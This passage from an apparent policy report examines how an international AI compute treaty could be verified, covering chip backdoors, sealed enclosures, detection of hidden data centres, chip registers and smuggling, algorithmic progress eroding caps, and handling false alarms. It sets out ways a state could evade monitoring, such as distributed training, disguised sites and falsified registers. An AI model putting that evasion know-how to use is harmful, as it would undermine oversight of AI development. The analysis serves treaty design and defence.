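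Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because no test can prove that a complex chip has no hidden function. If a backdoor opened only when the chip received one particular 128-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Examining the circuits is more promising, but AI chips are very complex and their designs are trade secrets. American inspectors would face the same problem with Chinese chips.

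The objection does not have to assume bad faith. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. A lock carries a greater security risk, because anyone who took control of it could shut down a country's data centres.

*Open designs* are part of the answer. A guarantee processor can be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish the whole design without revealing the AI chip's secrets. Each state could then take finished processors at random, cut them open, scan the circuits and compare them with the published plans. As with records, a random sample of a few hundred processors would probably expose a manufacturer that had altered 1% of them, if the scan could detect the change. But Baker and colleagues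 list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved research problem. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using processors from different manufacturers side by side and acting on the result most of them give, though this might give a compromised processor more chances to sabotage the system.

With *separate monitoring devices*, the parties do not have to trust the AI chip. Baker and colleagues favour separating monitoring from the AI chip because a single chip has to compromise between speed and security. The guarantee processor could sit in the network card, which handles a server's traffic and which data centres can replace. Network taps would be even further removed from the AI chip. However, a device outside the chip can detect less of what happens inside and cannot rule out a hidden function there. It can only monitor or restrict the paths through which someone might use that function.

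*Sealed enclosures* address the opposite fear, that the owner will tamper with the monitoring equipment. For reporting, the enclosure only has to be *tamper-evident*. If inspectors find a broken seal, they know they can't rely on that machine's records. A tamper-evident seal isn't enough to protect a lock, because a state that has openly left the treaty does not care whether anyone notices the broken seal. The enclosure would have to detect the intrusion and destroy the chip before the intruder could remove the lock, for example by releasing stored electricity into the chip's circuits.

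Manufacturers have used such enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. Even so, they think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available. AI chips are also harder to enclose, since one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the cooling must pass through the barrier. Putting many chips in one box makes the design easier, but a single break-in then removes the protection from all of them, and technicians cannot open the box to replace a faulty part.

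With these measures, rivals could plausibly adopt reporting devices well before locks. A weak reporting device can still add to other evidence, and inspectors can replace it if someone finds a flaw. A lock has to survive an attack by the state that owns it, and that state has to believe that nobody else can misuse it.

### The chips already in use

New designs would not affect the millions of chips already in data centres. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Waiting for owners to replace them would cost less but take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and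 late 2034.

Retrofitting existing hardware would be faster than redesigning the chip. Manufacturers might be able to add a licence check to existing chips through a firmware update, but the check would depend on the weak security already in those chips. Data centres could replace network cards or put whole racks in sealed enclosures, but this would give an attacker more places to get in than a redesigned chip would.

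The estimate of up to eight years is also too optimistic for a treaty with low limits. In that estimate, an old chip is displaced once leading developers no longer want it, but the chip still works and could help someone exceed the MIRI draft's limits. Under that treaty, inspectors would have to find and count the old chips, regardless of any locks on new chips.

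## How would undeclared chips and data centres be found?

Cryptographic monitoring covers only the data centres that inspectors know about, so a state could train a forbidden model in one it never reported. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of a treaty do. Inspectors know where the declared chips are, and new chips come from a few factories, but smaller hidden sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

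### Ten ways to look

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by whose cooperation they need. States can use five, the *national technical means*, without the suspected state's permission. Three are inspections, which need that state's consent. The last two depend on features built into chips, so the main chip-making countries would have to agree to them.

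| Needs | Method | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | The site is underground or looks like other industry |
| No permission | Whistleblowers | Secret projects that insiders know about | Few people know, or they are afraid to talk |
| No permission | Energy monitoring | Large, steady use of electricity | Other industries use as much |
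| No permission | Customs data | Unusual imports of chips and parts | The state makes its own chips or uses old ones |
| No permission | Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Front companies hide the buyer |
| Consent | Data centre inspections | Chips missing from the inventory, or signs of tampering | The operator hides hardware or falsifies logs |
| Consent | Chip factory inspections | How many chips a factory makes, and which types | Some production takes place elsewhere |
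| Consent | AI developer inspections | Forbidden code and projects | An organisation not registered as a developer does the work |
| Special chips | Location tracking | Chips that have left their registered site | The owner alters the chip or fakes its location |
| Special chips | Chip-based reporting | Forbidden uses, or too many chips linked together | The owner changes the firmware |

Most of these methods have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans inspections using satellite images, and economists have used China's electricity consumption to question its reported economic growth. Nvidia has sold graphics cards that detect when their owner is mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

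Inspections mainly check places that a state has declared. A treaty could extend them to suspected sites through *challenge inspections*, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at short notice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. China covers more than nine million square kilometres, so inspectors would need other evidence to choose where to search.

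### What a secret training run looks like from outside

Suppose each AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of what an H100 can theoretically do with 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, then needs

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,200 chips.

Each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, which would make 4.5 megawatts in total. The per-chip figure is between two published estimates for 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart give about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

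| Size of a 90-day training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI limit for a new model) | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10²³ FLOP (MIRI limit for further training) | 32 | 45 kilowatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for finding data centres by satellite at about 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody outside them knows by how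 much.

Ten megawatts would power about 7,100 of these chips, enough for 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A state could therefore train a new model with about 20 times the compute that the MIRI limit allows, at a site that satellites might overlook. In a year, it could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with about 80 chips and 110 kilowatts. Higher caps are much easier to check from space. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which a 10-megawatt site would take 11 years to reach.

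Electricity records can also fail to reveal a hidden data centre, because cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories draw power steadily day and night, as AI chips do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Investigators could plausibly visit every site above 10 megawatts, but not every site above 100 kilowatts, and a disguised facility would not appear on either list.

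A determined state might hide a large site too. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they do not rule it out. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could put one on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. They also found that an undersea site would be easiest to detect during construction, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables and those ships carry tracking transponders. Teague and colleagues consider an underground or disguised site on land more likely.

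Spreading the chips over many small sites would leave no large building to find, but it would cost more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B in this way, under the MIRI draft's restrictions, would cost about $441 million. It argues that financial investigators are well placed to uncover such spending. Spending on a smaller model would be harder to detect. The 320 chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices, which a government could easily hide in its budget.

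### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Since small data centres are hard to recognise, several proposals would track the chips instead. Chip production depends on few companies besides ASML and TSMC. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, and TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories able to make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. Inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, and compare that with the number of chips the factory reports.

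Each chip would then go into a register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that the entry start at the factory and record the chip's serial number, every owner, every transfer, its location and its declared purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last registered holder responsible for a missing chip, which would give companies good reason to find out what their customers do with the chips. Owners would also need to prove that a chip had been destroyed, or they could easily hide chips by falsely reporting them scrapped.

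Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check that the registered owner still has them. The 2025 proposal argues that a sample would probably be enough, because a large data centre needs so many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If 3,200 of them were missing, inspectors would have to check about 18,900 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 320 were missing, they would have to check about 189,000. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 19 or 189 inspectors, both fewer than the nuclear agency has.

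This calculation assumes that every chip is in the register, which would not be true at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is about 3,000 times as many as a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs. Investigators would also need to locate the chips, and Epoch has identified the buildings that house just 15% of them, although it was looking only for large facilities.

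A treaty would have to begin with a worldwide count of chips, in which owners declare what they have and inspectors compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Any chips missing from that count could stay hidden for as long as they worked.

### What smuggling reveals about chip counts

American export controls are a partial test of chip accounting. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia GPUs reached China by the end of 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). Such a wide range shows how little outsiders know about where the chips went. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was taking place, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal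 exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

Inspectors cannot rely on serial numbers printed on a box, because smugglers can move or replace the labels. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, smugglers allegedly used a hair dryer to remove the stickers from real Nvidia servers and put them on dummies, while the real machines went to China. In another case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand on chips worth at least $160 million, according to TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips*. A register should therefore identify each chip by its private key, which inspectors could check on the spot through attestation. Many older chips do not support attestation, so inspectors would have to open those servers.

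Inspectors can also have reasons to overlook smuggling. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia's checks on buyers often fall to local salespeople, who have an interest in selling more, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

The dummy-server case also shows how one kind of record can reveal false information in another. The servers, worth about $2.5 billion, had officially gone to a company in Bangkok. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run them. Nvidia disputes this and says a start-up's plans for growth are not a warning sign. Under a treaty, the people running the register could require proof of power and floor space before a large delivery.

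Ownership records would still not show remote use. Until the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models there. The register would have to record who uses the chips as well as who owns them, and distinguish smuggled chips from legal ones. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

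A treaty would have one advantage over export controls, because China would have agreed to the chip count and could prosecute smugglers on its own territory. But if the Chinese or American government were cheating, its officials could help hide the chips.

American sales records also don't cover chips that China makes itself. In September 2026, Huawei announced that its next AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count these chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes random visits to production lines and a register of chipmaking equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten believe no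 state could currently make leading AI chips in a secret factory, because such a factory is too large and complex. Unreported production at a known factory therefore seems the greater danger.

### People who know about the site

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers, accountants and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. According to Baker and colleagues, GPT-4's developers listed 287 contributors, Llama 3's listed 529 and Gemini's listed 1,254. If 300 people knew about a forbidden project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95%, compared with 26% if only 30 people knew.

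Baker and colleagues explain how a treaty could make reporting safer. A government may have cameras in an employee's office or control their computer, so encrypted messages are not enough. The verifier would have its own secure building near the workplace, and the state would have to send relevant employees there regularly. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Both sides would agree in advance on what the verifier may ask, to protect trade secrets.

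*Interviews* can expose a violation that nobody intended to report, because employees might not realise that they know anything important. For example, an engineer could truthfully say how many chips her team used last spring, and the verifier might find that the official declaration gives a lower number. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also lists polygraphs among the possible measures against covert projects. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

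Money and asylum could encourage people to report undeclared chips and data centres. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds shared $83 million. A treaty body would need to limit payments to allegations it could confirm, because people might otherwise invent them.

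These measures are weakest in closed states, where a government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and keep them under surveillance. It could also leave them off the list of employees available for interview. The verifier can compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and check whether the number of staff is plausible for the work, but this will not reveal military engineers who have never published anything. An offer of asylum may not persuade someone to come forward if their parents have to stay behind. The same programme would therefore probably uncover more in the United States than in China. American negotiators are likely to notice this imbalance. AI systems that take over engineering work would make it easier for any state to limit the number of people involved in a secret project.

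*National intelligence agencies* can look for people whom a state does not send to inspectors. They can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers without the state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than its own inspectors. But other countries may be unable to check such evidence, and an agency may not want to reveal its sources or methods.

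### How much do several methods add up to?

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with the monitoring of declared sites in six *layers*:

1. security features inside AI chips;
2. network taps;
3. sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Each layer is meant to cover every part of the agreement on its own, so the others still work if one fails. An attempt to defeat one layer may also expose the cheat to another. For example, a person who tampers with the chips might tell others about it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because they are too easy to evade.

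A cheating state would choose the violation least likely to be detected. If monitoring had a 99% chance of detecting forbidden training in a declared data centre but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden one, the state would build a hidden one, and better taps in declared data centres would not make it easier to find.

There are also fewer than six layers against a hidden site, since taps and sensors detect nothing in a building where nobody has installed them. Baker and colleagues fill this gap by tracing chips from factory to scrapyard and by using hardware that refuses forbidden work. Such locks are not yet available, which leaves chip tracing and the three layers that depend mostly on people. Suppose each of these four has a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre before it finishes a forbidden model. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

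1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%.

But whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence may all fail if only a few loyal people know about the site. Suppose this happens in half of all cases, and that each of the three methods has an 80% chance of success in the other half. Each still succeeds 40% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one of them or chip tracing finds the site falls to 70%. If the same loyal officials could also falsify the chip register, all four methods would fail together and the chance would be 50%.

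The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a treaty should next add a method that relies on different evidence. If the chance of detection were already 70%, another programme that depended on the same people would add almost nothing, whereas a method that was just as weak on its own but relied on different evidence would raise the chance to 82%.

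## How long would the limits hold as AI methods improve?

A fixed compute cap weakens even if every state obeys it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, although some of it comes from better training data. The main published estimates imply that a model that needs 100 times the permitted computation today would fit under the cap in 20 months to four years.

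### Three estimates of the speed

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 3x a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. It uses families of models that a developer trained by the same method at different sizes to estimate how much extra computation alone improves capability, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. Its central estimate of the gain from better methods is 6x a year, with a range from 1x (no gain) to 50x.

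MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each of several scores with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of about 60x.

If AI methods become *r* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a fixed compute cap allows what would have taken *r*ᵗ times as much compute at the start. The table applies this to the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

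| Gain per year | What the cap buys after three years, compared with today | Cap that would be equally strict after three years | Time until a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 16x | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.7 years |

If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell 60-fold a year, a training run at the cap could, after three years, match one that would have needed 216,000 times as much computation at the start. Individual models have improved about that fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training computation, and that reduction brought it under the MIRI cap.

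The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 3x figure covers only *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures also include improvements in later stages, and they measure how fast developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up is easier because of *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a small model, DistilBERT, that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Because distillation requires an existing model to learn from, MIRI's rates are a better guide to how soon a state could rebuild something like today's best models with little computation than to how soon it could surpass them under a cap.

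The data are also thin. The 6x estimate depends on twelve of Meta's Llama models, and the three families they belong to give 4x, 5x and 20x when used separately. MIRI's results for individual scores range from 2x to 30,000x a year. Removing two unusually wasteful models lowers the average to 44x but leaves the median at 16x. One critic still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to be trained for the benchmarks. MIRI's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 200x. Epoch AI's is 10x, with a range of 2x to 50x.

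### Would a cap slow the progress down?

Developers made these gains while greatly increasing the computation they used for training every year, and a cap would stop that increase. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, it could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as runs get larger: the switch to the *transformer*, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Gains of this kind would stop growing if a cap kept runs from getting larger.

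However, their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated the trend to runs 100,000 times that size. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion from a review of published methods and some small tests. He expects hardware limits to slow progress but probably not to halt it.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes, less optimistically, that only very tight caps would slow progress dramatically. It found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. Improving data may not depend much on large training runs either. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training computation grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

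Automated AI research could make progress faster than all these rates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that makes them capable. If this loop can run without more hardware, rules that were adequate at first could quickly become too weak. Epoch AI now considers such a loop less likely, because large gains may still need large training runs, but does not rule it out.

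### What a training cap does not catch

A developer could split a forbidden training run among many clusters, each too small to require registration. The sites would have to exchange much less data than chips in one building do, and the developers of Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, compressed that data heavily with almost no loss of quality. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds in simulations that such methods could defeat the MIRI draft's limits, though using more sites wastes more of the computation. It recommends basing the registration threshold on memory as well as computing power, since a site with little memory can hold only a small model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that a customer might split a run between cloud companies, which would struggle to notice unless they shared information.

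More computation at inference can make a permitted model more capable without further training, by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. Epoch AI cites an estimate that on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models achieved results that would otherwise have required about ten times the training computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a rule that identifies dangerous inference by the amount of computation would become less effective over time, just as a training cap would.

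*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already monitor. But the amount of inference needed depends on the task. MIRI cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

*Reinforcement learning* uses computation both to train the model and to run it many times, producing the attempts it learns from. A cap that counts only pre-training does not limit it. The MIRI draft also limits further training, but it would need to state whether the computation used to produce the attempts counts towards the total. Epoch AI says developers publish too little about the computation they use after pre-training to show how fast these methods are improving.

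Improving a public model avoids repeating most of the computation used to train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used for pre-training. For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, well below the MIRI draft's limit for further training. Josephson puts the model's final training run at about 2.8 million GPU hours, so sixteen unregistered chips of the same kind, working at the same speed, could do 1% of that computation in about ten weeks.

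A treaty cannot recall model weights once they are public. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading public models take up only about a terabyte, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more GPUs may run on a few. Even if everyone with a copy of a dangerous model deleted it, nobody could prove that they had. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor inference, including on small clusters.

### Lower caps and smaller clusters

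The parties could lower the cap on a schedule to offset better methods. If methods improved 6x a year, the MIRI cap would have to fall below 10²² FLOP after 2.6 years, into the range where the draft currently requires no monitoring. The parties would also have to agree on the rate. If they chose 3x and the true rate was 16x, the lowered cap would still allow about 150 times as much effective compute after three years as it did at the start. If they overestimated the rate, they would forbid a great deal of harmless work.

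*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let regulators revise thresholds quickly, but does not specify how experts should choose the new ones. MIRI set its thresholds low partly to allow for progress before a treaty takes effect. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* would instead set the limit so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least a set period to go from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. This is closer to what governments care about, but they would still have to forecast algorithmic progress to know how long the team would need.

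Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors would also have to monitor more chips. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. To remain equally strict, the exemption would have to shrink to a single H100 after two and a half years if AI methods improve 3x a year, or after one year if they improve 16x a year. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of distributed training. He thinks limits on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model.

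### Restricting the research itself

States could also try to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett thinks states would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, examines how states could check compliance with such restrictions but does not settle which research to forbid. It lists 28 mechanisms, some of which are not verification in the strict sense.

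Eight of the measures, including whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, concern secret projects. Investigators could also pose as recruiters for a forbidden project, or search homes, offices and computers under an international warrant. A judge accepted by the host country might approve each warrant. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which a state cannot refuse but no state has ever requested.

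Most of the others apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as AI companies, or to monitored chips:

| Mechanism | How it would work | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | An AI program reads code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only suspected violations | Someone must ensure that it reads everything and that nobody can trick it |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors work full-time inside the company, as they do at US nuclear power plants | Outsiders have access to trade secrets |
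| Workplace monitoring | Software records what researchers do on work devices, and they may have to leave personal devices outside | Constant surveillance of employees |
| Registration of research plans | Researchers submit their plans before they start | Delay, and nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Review before publication | Officials or AI programs check results before researchers publish them | Less open science |
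| Signed statements | Five or more employees from different divisions certify that no forbidden research is under way | Ineffective against a capable cheat |
| Record-keeping | The company keeps notes, code changes and computing logs, and hands over those that inspectors request | Weaker evidence than auditors provide |
| Tests of new models | An unexplained gain in capability triggers an investigation | Misses secret models, and test results are unreliable |
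| Review of training runs | Inspectors look for new methods or forbidden data in runs on monitored chips | Misses runs in secret data centres |
| Monitoring of inference | Programs scan prompts and answers for forbidden research | Exposes users' requests to scanning, and users can disguise their work |
| Approved models only | Chips run only models considered unable to do forbidden research | Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks the ability |

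Other mechanisms would have chip factories and suppliers of chip-design software look for forbidden work on better AI chips. States could also try to prevent AI systems from becoming good at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects, and automated checks to work best in declared organisations. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers need more chips to confirm them. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and most would probably obey the law. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

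If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain, which takes 2.6 years at 6x per year, would take at least 26 years. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because a secret state project could recruit some of the best researchers, and AI systems may soon do much of the research. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, although monitoring them closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

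The limits could greatly reduce scientific freedom. AI researchers often publish their methods and code, and some would need permission to start a project or report its results. Scher warns that governments could misuse the mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. This risk is small for whistleblower programmes and much larger for software that records everything a researcher does. A vague definition of forbidden research would add to the danger, because officials could apply it to work they disliked for other reasons.

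### Is it enough to buy a few years?

A temporary cap is enough if its purpose is to gain time. Buterin's proposed reduction in computing power, for example, would last only one or two years. If AI methods became 3 or 6 times more efficient each year, a cap set 100 times below the dangerous level would hold for longer than that, even without controls on research. Governments could use the time to test safety methods and build better monitoring.

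Barnett argues that waiting makes later controls more intrusive. He rates algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, whereas states that refuse inspections can change their minds. Rivals that did not trust the monitoring might have to switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, losing the economic benefits of existing AI as well. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but a simple calculation supports his argument for any pause meant to last a decade. Even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, a fixed compute cap would allow about 59,000 times as much effective compute after ten years.

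The case for a short pause is stronger, if the pause starts before models able to automate AI research have spread. But if research continued freely and made training 6 times more efficient each year, the same chips could do 36 times as much after a two-year pause. Capabilities could then jump suddenly with developers' first large training runs, so even a short pause might need some limits on research or a gradual return to large runs.

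## What would happen to a state that cheated or stayed outside?

A state suspected of cheating would have to answer questions and then admit inspectors. If the inspectors confirmed a violation, the state could face penalties ranging from losing its chips to military attack. A state that never joined could lose access to AI chips, and under the MIRI draft other states could attack its AI projects too. None of these penalties would reliably stop a nuclear-armed great power.

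### From a failed check to an accusation

A case might begin with a hash that does not match the prover's records. The mismatch proves that two sets of data differ, but not which one is wrong or why. A failing disk may have damaged the prover's copy, or an engineer may have assigned the packets to the wrong job. The prover may have replaced the packets to hide forbidden work. The verifier's tap may be faulty, or a hostile verifier may have built it to incriminate an honest rival. The fibre splitters in Cankaya's design let the prover see each hash as the tap sends it and object immediately.

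The path from mismatch to penalty has six steps. The deadlines and powers below come from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

1. *Mismatch.* The auditing clusters repeat the check, if possible with a backup copy of the data.
2. *Request for more data.* The accusing state asks for an explanation. The accused state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.
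3. *Inspection.* If the answer is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. A day is long enough to erase a disk, but not to remove thousands of chips unseen.
4. *Attribution.* Inspectors judge whether the cause was a fault, a company acting alone or the government.
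5. *Political decision.* The council decides whether the state violated the treaty.
6. *Penalty.* The council can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, including force.

Other governments will want evidence before they join sanctions, but they have no access to the auditing environment. Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains that early protocols let a victim detect cheating but not prove it to anyone else. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi added a proof, called a certificate, that any third party can check. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), the certificate need not reveal any honest party's private data. Under a treaty, two contradictory statements signed by the prover could serve the same purpose. But a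 prover who blames a broken disk may not have signed anything false, and a certificate cannot prove intent.

### Thirty false alarms a day

Suppose inspectors make 3,000 checks a day in each of 1,000 data centres, and one check in 100,000 fails because of a fault rather than cheating. The 3 million daily checks would produce 30 false alarms a day, or about 11,000 a year. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

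If one data centre falsifies 0.1% of its records, it adds about three failures a day to the existing 30 false alarms. A failure picked at random then has only a 9% chance of being a real violation.

Inspectors can do much better by counting failures at each site. Across all 1,000 data centres, chance alone would produce three or more failures at one site in one day less than twice a year. The cheating data centre would reach three on more than half of days, and almost certainly at least once within a week. A more careful cheat that falsified 0.01% of its records would seldom reach three in a day, but it would have about ten failures a month, compared with an average of 0.9 at an honest site.

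These figures assume that faults are independent, but a bad disk or software update can cause hundreds of failures in an afternoon, so inspectors need more data before they accuse anyone. A broken disk should damage records regardless of their content. If the missing records all come from hours when the chips were drawing full power but the declared jobs were small, a fault is a much less likely explanation. The parties could also agree that losing more than a certain share of records is itself a violation, so that inspectors would not have to prove intent.

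### When does cheating pay?

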